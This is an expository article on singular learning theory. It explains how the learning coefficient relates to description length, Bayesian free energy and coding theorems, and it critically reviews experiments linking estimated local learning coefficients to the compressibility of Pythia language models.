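# Learning coefficients, description length and compressibility as measures of neural network complexity

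## The learning coefficient and description length

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators have developed the theory since the late 1990s. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex a model is relative to the data it has to describe.

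Here, a parameter w is one full setting of a model's d adjustable numbers. A large network has many parameters that fit its training data equally well but disagree on new inputs. The common idea that training finds the simple ones explains little without a definition of "simple". The count d can't distinguish between them because it is the same for every parameter in a network. Two better candidates for measuring simplicity are description length, which is the number of bits needed to communicate a solution, and the learning coefficient. Description length is the older idea. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues proved a coding theorem connecting the two in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025).

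### Codes and probabilities

Suppose a sender encodes symbols as strings of bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where each one ends. Then the sum of 2^(−length) over the codewords is at most 1 (the Kraft inequality). Code lengths therefore correspond to probabilities. A symbol with probability 1/8 can have a codeword of three bits, and in general a symbol x with probability p(x) can have one of −log₂ p(x) bits, up to rounding. The theory usually uses natural logarithms, which give lengths in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

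A sender who builds the code from the wrong distribution wastes bits. If the data come from q and the code from p, the average waste per data point is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

K = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best code uses about 0.47 bits per toss over a long run, while a code for a fair coin uses 1 bit. The KL divergence is the difference, 0.53 bits. For a model with parameter w, K(w) is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that w defines. A language model's usual training loss is an average code length per token, so K(w) is also the loss at w minus the loss of the true distribution.

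Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) summarises it as the idea that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. Rissanen's original version used a two-part code, in which the sender first describes a hypothesis and then uses it to encode the data. The best hypothesis minimises the sum of the two lengths. A hypothesis that lists the data leaves nothing to encode in the second part, but its own description is as long as the data.

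The number of bits a hypothesis should take grows with the amount of data. Suppose the sender wants to communicate the bias of a coin after n tosses. The bias is a real number, so the sender has to round it to a grid with some spacing s, and naming a grid point takes about log(1/s) nats. Rounding makes the data part longer. K is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so an error of size s adds about s² nats per toss (times a constant), or n·s² over all the tosses. The combined length of the hypothesis and data is smallest when s is proportional to 1/√n, and the hypothesis then takes about log √n, or ½ log n, nats. For a million tosses that is about ten bits, and any further digits would describe noise. A model with d such numbers needs about (d/2) log n nats.

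The curvature of the bowl matters too, but much less. The Fisher information matrix describes this curvature by measuring how fast the distribution changes as the parameter moves. In the expansion that Grünwald and Roos give for Bayesian codes, the matrix enters only through half the logarithm of its determinant, which does not grow with n. If the bowl becomes four times as steep in one direction, the grid there has to be twice as fine, which adds one bit to the description length regardless of n. Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor for Inference of Parametric Distributions*, interpreted this trade-off geometrically for such models, relating simplicity to how many distributions can be distinguished from a sample of size n.

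### Where the classical count breaks down

The argument for (d/2) log n applies only to regular models, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is invertible everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular.

Neural networks fail both. In a network with ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the output. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives another case. If a column of one weight matrix is zero, the matching row of the matrix before it can take any values without changing the output. Directions like these, in which the parameter can move with no effect or an unusually small effect on the loss, are called degeneracies. At a degenerate point the Fisher matrix has determinant zero. The logarithm of zero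 is minus infinity, so the correction that was supposed to stay small becomes infinite and the formula no longer works.

Even without that breakdown, the count would be of little use. For a network with a million parameters and a million samples, (d/2) log n is about ten million bits, or ten per sample. The figure is the same for a solution that memorises the data and one that follows a general rule. Levine also points out that large networks can reach zero training error on labels that are pure noise, so a bound based only on the number of parameters cannot explain why the same networks do well on real labels.

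### The volume law

The remedy is to measure how much room the good solutions take up. Let V(ε) be the volume of parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. If the sender is content with any parameter in that set, the cost of pointing to it is the logarithm of the total volume divided by V(ε), so a roomy set has a short description. Watanabe showed that when K is an analytic function (one with a convergent power series around each point), the volume obeys a simple law as ε goes to zero:

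V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(r−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The whole number r, between 1 and d, is the multiplicity, and c is a constant. When r is 1 and ε is small, halving the error shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, so λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the error.

Four examples with d = 2 show what λ depends on. Let x and y each range from −1 to 1, so the total area is 4.

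For K = x² + y², the good set is a disc of radius √ε with area πε. This is the regular case, with λ = 1 = d/2.

The function K = x² does not depend on y, so the good set is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2. Its area is 4√ε, which gives λ = 1/2.

For K = x²y², the good set is a cross around the two axes, where |xy| ≤ √ε. In one quadrant, every y is in the set when x is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. When x is larger, y can go up to √ε/x, and integrating this contributes √ε log(1/√ε). The four quadrants together have area 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The exponent is again 1/2, but the leading term now has a factor of log(1/ε), so r = 2.

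For K = x⁴, with y again irrelevant, the strip has half-width ε^(1/4) and area 4ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| K | λ | r | Share of the square at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| x² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

When K = x², y is unused, and deleting it leaves a regular model in x alone. The classical theory can handle this kind of degeneracy if d is replaced by the number of directions in which the loss curves, which is the rank of the Fisher matrix. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains why this fix fails in general (RLCT, short for real log canonical threshold, is the algebraic geometers' name for λ). When K = x⁴, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the rank is zero and the model appears to have no working parameters,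 even though changing x changes the loss. The volume law more sensibly counts x as half a parameter, because x adds 1/4 to λ and a fully used parameter adds 1/2.

The cross also has rank zero at its centre, even though it depends on both x and y. It is the loss of about the smallest possible two-layer network, which multiplies its input by x and then by y and should output zero. Starting from the centre, changing either weight alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it.

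Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives a rule for finding λ when K is a product of even powers. With a uniform prior, λ is the smallest value of 1/(2k) among the factors u^(2k), and r is the number of factors with that value. The rule reproduces the results for x⁴ and x²y². A sum such as x² + y² needs a change of coordinates first. Substituting x = u and y = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by |u|. A factor |u|^h in the area element changes 1/(2k) to (h + 1)/(2k), which here gives the correct value, 2/2 = 1. Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees that a suitable change of coordinates always exists, but finding it for a real network is infeasible, so researchers estimate λ by sampling.

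Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate a local version of the learning coefficient. They take one solution w\* and a small ball around it in which no parameter has a lower loss, and apply the volume law inside the ball. The exponent is the local learning coefficient (LLC) of w\*. On the cross, every point of the axes has an LLC of 1/2, though only the centre has multiplicity 2. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest LLC among its best parameters. In a regular model, the LLC is d/2 whatever the data. In a singular model, it depends on the data distribution and can differ between solutions, as a measure of simplicity must if it is to distinguish solutions within one network.

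The LLC is related to the earlier idea of flat minima. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that a solution in a wide, flat basin takes fewer bits to describe, because the sender can state its weights with less precision. The same reasoning applies to the volume law, but with a different definition of flatness. Replacing x² with 100x² makes the strip ten times narrower, but this changes only the constant c, and λ stays at 1/2. Lau and colleagues also prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC, whereas even a change of units can alter curvature.

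### Free energy and the choice between solutions

Bayesian statistics supplies the link from volume to preference. Start with a prior φ(w), which spreads probability over the parameters before any data arrive. The free energy of a model is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and its prior together assign to n data points:

Fₙ = −log ∫ p(data | w) φ(w) dw

Since code lengths are negative log probabilities, Fₙ is itself a code length. It belongs to a code that averages over all the parameters and never names one. Watanabe's main theorem gives its size for large n:

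Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (r−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss on the sample at an optimal parameter w₀. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and r = 1, which gives the classical (d/2) log n term.

The λ log n term comes from the volume law. Relative to the optimum, a parameter with divergence K(w) has a weight of roughly e^(−nK(w)) in the integral. This weight is close to 1 when K(w) is well below 1/n and negligible when it is well above, so the integral is roughly the volume V(1/n), which is c n^(−λ) (log n)^(r−1). The negative logarithm of that expression gives both complexity terms. The full proof must also handle random fluctuations in the sample. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the proof's assumptions, chiefly that the log-likelihoods are analytic, that the parameter space is bounded and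 that the variance of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant multiple of K. The coefficient λ also determines prediction error when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, since the expected KL divergence of the Bayesian forecast from that distribution is then about λ/n.

The expansion also holds in a neighbourhood of a single solution, with that solution's own loss and LLC. Wang and Murfet (2026) use this in *Patterning* to compare two solutions, A and B. The posterior is the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to parameters given the data. The log posterior odds of A against B are F_B − F_A, the difference of their free energies. If the two solutions have equal loss, the terms in n cancel and leave (λ_B − λ_A) log n. The odds of A against B are therefore about n^(λ_B − λ_A), leaving aside constants and powers of log n, which favours the solution with the lower coefficient.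 If λ_B is larger than λ_A by 1/2, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of A at a million samples. The prior affects only the constant, so a prior that favoured B by a thousand to one would roughly cancel these odds.

When the losses differ, accuracy wins in the end, though the end can be a long way off. Let A have λ = 10 and B have λ = 50, and let B's loss be lower by 0.0001 nats per sample. Then

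F_A − F_B = 0.0001 n − 40 log n

At a million samples, A's loss term is 100 nats higher than B's but its complexity term is 553 nats lower, so the posterior favours A overwhelmingly. A's lead is greatest at 400,000 samples and then shrinks, because the loss term grows in proportion to n while the complexity term grows only logarithmically. The two solutions are level at about 6.3 million samples, and at ten million B is ahead by 355 nats. The bounded terms left out of this sum shift the crossing only slightly, since a change of ten nats in either direction moves it by about 100,000 samples.

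Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who has led much of the work on neural networks, described the general pattern to Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In a model with ten parameters, for example, the loss might be a sum of ten squares near the deepest minimum, nine squares near a shallower one, and eight near one shallower still. The LLCs of these minima are 5, 4.5 and 4. As data accumulate, the posterior should jump from the shallower, more degenerate minima to the deeper, more complex ones. Murfet added that the theorem concerns large n, and that unknown lower-order terms could in principle hide such jumps in a real system.

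Another limitation is that Watanabe's theorem describes Bayesian learning, while people train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which moves a single parameter vector downhill on small batches of data. Levine treats it as an open question whether stochastic gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. The factor of n^(λ_B − λ_A) is therefore proven for an ideal Bayesian learner but is still a conjecture for a network trained in the ordinary way.

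## A code whose length is set by the learning coefficient

The code behind the free energy averages over all of a model's parameters, whereas a two-part code specifies a single hypothesis. In a regular model, both codes are about (d/2) log n nats longer than the ideal. Urdshals and colleagues proved that the two also agree in singular models, with the learning coefficient λ in place of d/2. Murfet, who led the project, had suggested in the earlier post *Simple versus short* that singular learning theory could provide a correct general treatment of description length, but nobody had yet proved the results.

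The theorem is about redundancy, which is the number of nats a code uses beyond what the true distribution q would need. If the first part of the message names a distribution p, the redundancy on data x₁, …, xₙ is

Rₙ = (length of p's name) + Σ log( q(xᵢ) / p(xᵢ) )

Theorem 1 states that, under conditions discussed below, there is a two-part code with

Rₙ = λ log n − (r−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

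for independent data from any q that the model can represent. Here λ and r are the learning coefficient and multiplicity for that q. The sender and receiver don't need to know q in advance. For each n they agree on one code, in which some distributions have short names and others have long ones.

### How the code names a hypothesis

A model contains infinitely many distributions, so the sender has to round. The sender and receiver pick a tolerance ε and agree on a finite grid of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within a KL divergence of ε from some grid point. The grid is in the space of distributions because a rectangular grid of parameters would contain many points that define nearly the same distribution, and the sender would waste bits choosing between them. Regular models don't have this duplication, so a rectangular grid with spacing 1/√n is good enough for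 them.

Each grid point g then needs a code length. Let V_g(ε) be the volume of parameters whose distributions are within ε of g. The name of g has length

log( total parameter volume / V_g(ε) )

If a thousandth of the parameter space lands within ε of g, the name takes about ten bits. These are not quite valid code lengths, because the neighbourhoods of different grid points overlap and the implied probabilities can add up to more than 1. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and argue that a careful choice of grid points keeps the error small. The theorem still holds if the overlap is bounded. For example, if no distribution is in more than eight neighbourhoods, adding three bits to every name makes the code valid for every n.

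Once the data arrive, the sender finds the distribution in the model that gives them the highest probability and picks the nearest grid point. The sender then transmits that point's label, followed by the data encoded with that point's distribution.

### Why the tolerance is proportional to 1/n

Even the best-fitting distribution differs from q, because the sample is noisy. Its KL divergence from q is of order 1/n, so it wastes a bounded number of nats over the whole dataset. Rounding to the grid adds at most about ε nats per data point, or nε in total, and naming the grid point takes about λ log(1/ε) nats.

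With λ = 1/2 and a million data points, rounding at ε = 1/n adds about one nat to the data part. A tolerance a hundred times finer would remove at most that nat and make the name 2.3 nats longer. If the tolerance were a hundred times coarser, the name would be 2.3 nats shorter, but the data part could grow by 99 nats. The total length is roughly λ log(1/ε) + nε, which is smallest at ε = λ/n. Urdshals and colleagues set ε = a/n, with the constant a large enough that q is very probably within ε of the chosen grid point.

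### From the volume to the theorem

We still need to find V_g(ε) at this tolerance. The volume law from the previous section does not apply directly, because it describes the parameters around a fixed q, whereas g depends on the sample. V_g also uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, and KL divergence is not symmetric.

The proof deals with both problems by assuming that, for some m > 0, every distribution in the model gives every outcome a probability of at least m. The KL divergence between two distributions is then between 1/2 and 1/(2m) times the squared distance between them. Reversing the direction of the divergence, or moving the centre from q to a nearby grid point, therefore changes the tolerance by at most a constant factor. So the volume around g lies between two volumes around q, both at tolerances proportional to ε. Multiplying ε by a constant C adds only about λ log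 C to the logarithm of the volume, which does not grow with n. Substituting a/n into the volume law then gives the two leading terms of the theorem.

The table gives the length of the name for a million data points in each of the four two-parameter examples from the previous section, first from the leading terms alone and then from the actual volume at ε = 1/n.

| K | λ | r | Leading terms | From the actual volume |
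|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 1 | 19.9 bits | 20.3 bits |
| x² | 1/2 | 1 | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 2 | 6.2 bits | 7.0 bits |
| x⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 5.0 bits | 5.0 bits |

For x²y², the log log n term shortens the name by 3.8 bits. With a trillion data points, the λ log n term would double to 19.9 bits, but this reduction would grow by only one bit.

### What was already known

Watanabe proved the formula more than 25 years ago, in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines*, for the stochastic complexity. As defined there, this is the expected redundancy of the Bayesian mixture code. The abstract of *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) uses "free energy" and "Bayesian stochastic complexity" as names for the same quantity.

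The mixture code can encode the data one point at a time, using the Bayesian forecast from the points already sent. The expected redundancy at each step is the forecast's KL divergence from the truth, which is about λ/k after k points. Summing λ/k from k = 1 to n gives a total of roughly λ log n. In one of Watanabe's examples, a network has two tanh units and four weights, and the true function is zero. Its λ is 2/3, compared with 2 for a regular model with four parameters. At a million data points, the mixture code's redundancy is therefore about 13 bits for the network and 40 bits for the regular model.

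Theorem 1 adds an explicit hypothesis. A two-part message gives the receiver a single distribution that accounts for the data, whereas a mixture message gives only the data. The two-part message can't be shorter than a mixture message over the same grid with the same weights, because the mixture adds up the probabilities from all the grid points and the two-part code uses only one of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call two-part codes generally suboptimal and note that choosing a precision for a network's weights is awkward. The theorem limits the disadvantage in principle, because naming a hypothesis lengthens the message by only a bounded number of nats, no matter how much data there is.

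### The code depends on the architecture

The sender and receiver share the architecture in advance, so the message doesn't need to describe it. Which distributions have short codes depends on how much of the architecture's parameter volume produces each one.

Three tiny networks multiply their input by one weight, by two weights in succession, and by three in succession, with every weight between −1 and 1. All three can represent the same functions, which are multiplication by any slope between −1 and 1. K is the squared error in the slope. For a million data points and ε = 1/n, a name has to specify the slope to within 0.001.

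| Weights in a row | Name of slope 0 | Name of slope 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 2 | 7.0 bits | 10.5 bits |
| 3 | 5.0 bits | 12.0 bits |

Extra layers make the zero function cheaper and slope 1/2 more expensive, though the set of available functions hasn't changed.

Watanabe's *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* shows that the learning coefficient λ of an oversized network depends on the prior. Suppose a network has 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output, for a total of 1,200 parameters, and five hidden units are enough to produce the true function. With a prior that is positive everywhere, such as a uniform one, Watanabe's bound gives λ ≤ 77.5, because each of the 95 spare units adds at most 1/2. Jeffreys' prior instead weights parameters by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which makes it independent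 of the coordinates and zero at the degenerate points. Under that prior λ is 600, half the number of parameters. At a million data points, the complexity term is at most about 1,500 bits in the first case and about 12,000 in the second. The whole reduction comes from counting parameter volume, and counting distinguishable distributions instead would remove it.

Arguably, the message should also describe the architecture. Troiani and Murfet include this description in a related bound, where it adds a constant that doesn't depend on n or the data, and λ still multiplies log n. The constant matters less as n grows. For a dataset of fixed size, however, a designer could make almost any answer look simple by building it into the architecture, and the added complexity would show up only in the constant.

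### Other description lengths for large models

Theorem 1 holds d fixed while n grows, which is an odd limit for networks with more parameters than data points. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2023) studies linear and kernel models with more parameters than data points. A standard code, normalised maximum likelihood, gives each possible dataset a probability proportional to the highest likelihood that any parameter assigns to it. In linear regression with d > n, each dataset has a parameter that fits it perfectly, so the total of these likelihoods over all datasets is infinite and the code doesn't exist.

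Dwivedi and colleagues replace it with codes based on ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. They choose the best penalty for each direction in which the inputs vary, and add the cost of stating the penalties. Before that addition, each direction costs

½ log( 1 + ρθ²/σ² ) nats

where ρ is the total squared variation of the inputs in that direction, θ is the true coefficient and σ² is the variance of the noise. If ρθ²/σ² is 0.01, the direction costs 0.005 nats, and if it is a million, the cost is 6.9 nats. Since ρ grows in proportion to n, every direction with a real signal eventually costs about ½ log n, as in the classical count. With random Gaussian inputs, the full complexity measure rises linearly with d as long as d is below n, and only about as fast as log d beyond that.

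The learning coefficient does not capture these distinctions. A linear model whose inputs vary in every direction is regular, so λ is d/2 whether the coefficients are large or tiny. The ridge-based measure does not cover losses shaped like x²y² or x⁴, because the loss of a linear model is always quadratic.

Other researchers obtain a description length from the training process. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) showed experimentally that deep networks compress their training data even when the code length includes the parameters. Yang and colleagues use a code in which the receiver repeats the training run. The sender encodes each new block of labels with a network trained on the earlier blocks, so no weights are sent. The prequential regret is the length of this code minus the labels' code length under the final network. On two image datasets, CIFAR-10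 and CIFAR-100, it tracked the generalisation gap with correlations above 0.9. The code's length depends on the training algorithm as well as the architecture, so it can reflect effects of training that Theorem 1 leaves out. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) develops description-length objectives with asymptotic guarantees for training Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

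### How far the assumptions reach

Theorem 1 requires that the model can represent q exactly, which is surely false for language. If the best parameter needs 0.0001 nats more per data point than q does, the redundancy at a million points includes an extra 100 nats, or 144 bits, that no scheme for encoding the parameter can remove. The mixture code can still be analysed in this case, because Watanabe's expansion of the free energy also covers models that can't represent q exactly, under a condition on the variance. The two-part code probably behaves similarly, but Theorem 1 doesn't cover that case.

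The assumption of independent data is a more serious problem. Urdshals and colleagues call it a severe weakness for applications to language, where each token depends on the ones before it. Extensions to dependent data usually assume some form of ergodicity (roughly, that one long sample reveals the whole distribution), which natural language probably also violates. For pretraining, they propose treating each full context window as a single data point, which is reasonable if the training pipeline feeds in the windows independently.

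This repair makes two other assumptions more demanding, that the number of outcomes is finite and that all probabilities are at least m. Both hold for a language model with bounded weights, and Urdshals and colleagues expect that the first could be relaxed. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and windows of 2,048 tokens, there are about 10^9,600 possible outcomes, so m has to be below 10^−9,600. The constant factor in the proof grows like 1/m, so the proof's bound on the remainder is more than 22,000λ nats. The leading term, λ log n, is only about 21λ nats for a billion windows. The true remainder may be far smaller than the bound, but at this scale the theorem gives no useful guarantee about the length of an actual message.

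The proof also requires Watanabe's condition that the log-likelihood is analytic in the parameters. Networks with tanh units satisfy this condition, but ReLU networks do not, because the ReLU function is not differentiable at zero.

Urdshals and colleagues add that their framework doesn't yet explain what models gain from post-training, meaning fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. It also can't handle most measures of what a base model can do, which concern long responses to a prompt rather than the compression of internet text. They think it plausible that the loss and the LLC remain informative in these settings, but leave the question open.

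### A code that nobody runs

Theorem 1 proves that a code exists. To use it on a large network, the two parties would have to build the grid and measure the parameter volume around each point, and the sender would have to find the best-fitting distribution in the entire model. None of this is feasible. The argument also doesn't involve gradient descent, so the theorem holds whether or not training finds a distribution with a short name.

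The name also identifies a distribution rather than a particular set of weights. V_g(ε) counts every parameter that produces nearly the same distribution, wherever it is in parameter space, so two trained networks that make identical predictions get the same name even if one is in a much more degenerate region than the other. Storing the weights of one of those networks is a different problem. For that, the LLC at that solution matters, and the rounding has to happen in parameter space, as it does in quantization.

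## Compressibility of trained language models

Quantization shrinks a trained network by rounding each weight to the nearest point on a grid. A coarser grid needs fewer bits per weight but raises the loss. The network's compressibility is how coarse the grid can get before the loss rises by a set amount. Urdshals and colleagues argue informally that the LLC at the trained solution sets this limit, and they test the idea on a family of language models.

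### From volume to bits per weight

Suppose a network with d weights has reached a solution w\*, and a user will accept a loss increase of up to ε. Rounding each weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing h moves it by at most h/2, so the rounded network lies in a cube of volume h^d centred on w\*. The result is acceptable if the whole cube fits inside the region around w\* where K, here the loss minus the loss at w\*, is at most ε.

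Urdshals and colleagues replace this condition with a simpler one, that the cube has no more volume than the region. By the volume law, the region's volume is about ε^λ, leaving out constants and the logarithmic factor, where λ is the LLC. The coarsest allowed grid then has

h^d ≈ ε^λ

The number of levels per weight is proportional to 1/h, and the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels, so

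bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

In a regular model with d parameters, the local learning coefficient (LLC) is d/2, and each weight needs ½ log₂(1/ε) bits to keep the increase in loss within about ε. A solution with half that LLC should need half as many bits per weight.

Replacing the region with a cube is the weak step, because a cube can have less volume than the region and still stick out of it. Suppose K = x², x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.0001. The region is then a strip 0.02 wide and 2 long, which has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2. Ten such squares fit along each axis, which gives the formula's answer of ¼ log₂(1/ε), or 3.3 bits per weight. But rounding on this grid can move x by 0.1, which raises K to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. Keeping the rounded weights inside the strip requires a grid spacing of 0.02, which means 100 levels, or ½ log₂(1/ε)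 = 6.6 bits per weight.

A more efficient code would use 6.6 bits for x and none for y, for a total of λ log₂(1/ε), as the volume argument predicts. A uniform grid can't do this, because it uses as many bits for y as for x. The table compares the formula's leading term with the number of bits a uniform grid needs at ε = 0.0001.

| K | Solution (x, y) | λ | Formula, bits per weight | Uniform grid, bits per weight |
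|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | (0, 0) | 1 | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| x² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| x⁴ | (0, 0) | 1/4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| x²y² | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| x²y² | (0, 1/2) | 1/2 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

The two solutions of x²y² have the same LLC, yet one needs 2.4 more bits per weight than the other.

Suppose that K = c(x₁² + … + x_k²) and the other d − k weights have no effect, so the LLC is k/2. At the corners of a cube of side h centred on the minimum, K is ckh²/4, so a uniform grid needs √(ck/ε) levels per weight to keep K within ε. Doubling the LLC adds half a bit per weight, whatever d is. Quadrupling c adds a whole bit per weight without changing the LLC. So a higher LLC tends to make a network harder to quantize, but the relationship differs from the one in the formula, and the total curvature ck matters more directly than the LLC.

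### Estimating the LLC

To test the idea on a real network, researchers need a value for its LLC. Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that scales to large models. It draws parameters at random from the neighbourhood of w\*, with probability proportional to

exp( −nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖² )

Here L is the average loss, γ controls how tightly the draws stay around w\*, and nβ is an inverse temperature, which controls how strongly they favour low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss, scaled up:

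λ̂ = nβ ( average of L(w) − L(w\*) )

Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ recovers the learning coefficient λ because of how parameter volume is distributed across loss levels. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume density at excess loss K is proportional to K^(λ−1). Weighting it by e^(−nβK) gives a distribution with mean λ/(nβ). For example, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for K = x² and 1/(4nβ) for K = x⁴.

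The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameter slightly down the gradient of the loss on a small batch of data, pulls it back towards w\*, and adds random noise. If the steps are small enough and the run is long enough, the parameters along the path should approximately follow the desired distribution.

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges for neural networks, and that without a known answer it is hard to tell whether it has. Mathematicians have calculated exact learning coefficients for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, so *From Global to Local* (2025) uses these networks to benchmark samplers. A version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight performed best. Urdshals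 and colleagues use a sampler of this kind.

### The experiments on Pythia

Pythia is a suite of language models trained on the same text in the same order, with public checkpoints from throughout training. Urdshals and colleagues used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. The runs continue to step 143,000, but the later checkpoints showed signs of instability.

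Their quantizer clips weights to the range from −m to m and rounds the rest to evenly spaced levels. For each number of levels, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss. They then found the critical number of levels, the smallest at which the loss increased by no more than 0.5 nats per token. They chose 0.5 because the loss curves bend sharply around there, and other tolerances gave similar results. This is a large increase for a language model, since it lowers the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the actual next tokens by about 39%.

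The critical number of levels rose with the estimated LLC in every model. Straight lines fitted over selected ranges of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98. The quantizer failed at step 90,000 for the 14-million- and 70-million-parameter models. When Urdshals and colleagues set m to the largest weight instead of searching for it, the critical number still rose with the LLC, but the straight-line fits were worse.

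Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

- **Factorization** replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones by discarding its least important components. The fraction of parameters that a model had to keep mostly rose with its LLC. In the 6.9-billion model it levelled off late in training, possibly because the bend in that model's loss curve had moved to between 1 and 1.5 nats.
- **Relative noise** perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. Checkpoints with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, as expected.
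- **Absolute noise** perturbs all weights by the same typical amount. The pattern was more complicated, probably because the weights themselves change size during training.
- **Pruning** removed randomly chosen attention heads and then retrained the model for 1,000 steps. The resulting curves were so rugged that Urdshals and colleagues did not plot critical values against the LLC.

The formula given by Urdshals and colleagues is linear in *bits*, so it predicts that the number of levels grows exponentially with the LLC, not linearly as they say. Linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a narrow range. If the levels grew exponentially and tripled from the first checkpoint to the last, a straight line would still fit with an R² of about 0.98. The high R² therefore supports a steady increase but can't confirm the formula.

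### Training time as a rival explanation

Except in the three smallest models, the estimated LLC rises smoothly with the training step. The critical number of levels also rises, and Urdshals and colleagues point out that its curves look much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. Any other quantity that grew steadily during training would also correlate with the critical number of levels.

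Other researchers had already connected quantization to training time without using the LLC. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that larger models and models trained on fewer tokens degrade less when quantized. *Training dynamics impact post-training* (2025) describes the principles behind this sensitivity to quantization as still poorly understood. The LLC might explain it, but the Pythia fits would look the same if the LLC merely increased with training and explained nothing about quantization.

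Shared trends can account for much of the correlation between two measures taken during training. In a November 2026 study of Pythia-1B, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun compared the curvature of the loss for each attention head and feed-forward block with the effect of deleting that component. Across 154 checkpoints, the median rank correlation was 0.59, but it fell to 0.15 after they controlled for the training step, the loss and the size of the weights. With the same controls, changes in curvature from one checkpoint to the next correlated with changes in effect at 0.51, although much of that correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model.

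Urdshals and colleagues report no comparable analysis for compression. A more direct test would compare networks that have different LLCs at the same training step. Such networks should be easy to produce, because Lau and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum changes the estimated LLC.

### The size of the estimates

The estimated LLCs are in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of weights. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight. For an LLC of 500 and a billion weights, that is 0.0000005 bits per weight, whereas a grid with only three levels takes 1.6.

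Constants that the formula leaves out could account for some of the difference, but they can't correct the predicted slope. Going from 20 levels to 21 takes another 0.07 bits per weight, so the LLC of a billion-weight model would have to rise by 70 million. Either the estimates are far too low or something other than the formula produces the correlation. If the constants changed during training, they, rather than the LLC, would explain the increase in bits.

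Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistic values among the serious problems with current practice, and they warn that the estimates may be systematically biased. The calculations of Ji and colleagues suggest one reason. When the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. In the Pythia experiments nβ was 30 and γ was 300, which makes the contribution ½ · μ/(μ + 10). A direction with curvature 0.1 adds only 0.005, although it counts for a full ½ in the true LLC. The estimate is therefore a soft count of the sharply curved directions, and a billion gently curved ones could go almost unrecorded.

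If the loss curves gently in every direction, the formula reduces to a constant times the total curvature, which also determines how fine a uniform grid must be. An increase in total curvature would then raise both the LLC estimate and the critical number of levels, even if the true LLC stayed the same. This can't be the full explanation, however, because on the bracket-matching task that Ji and colleagues studied, the curvature of every component in Pythia-1B fell during training, by a median factor of 9.4, and rose again only late. Curvature may behave differently on ordinary text.

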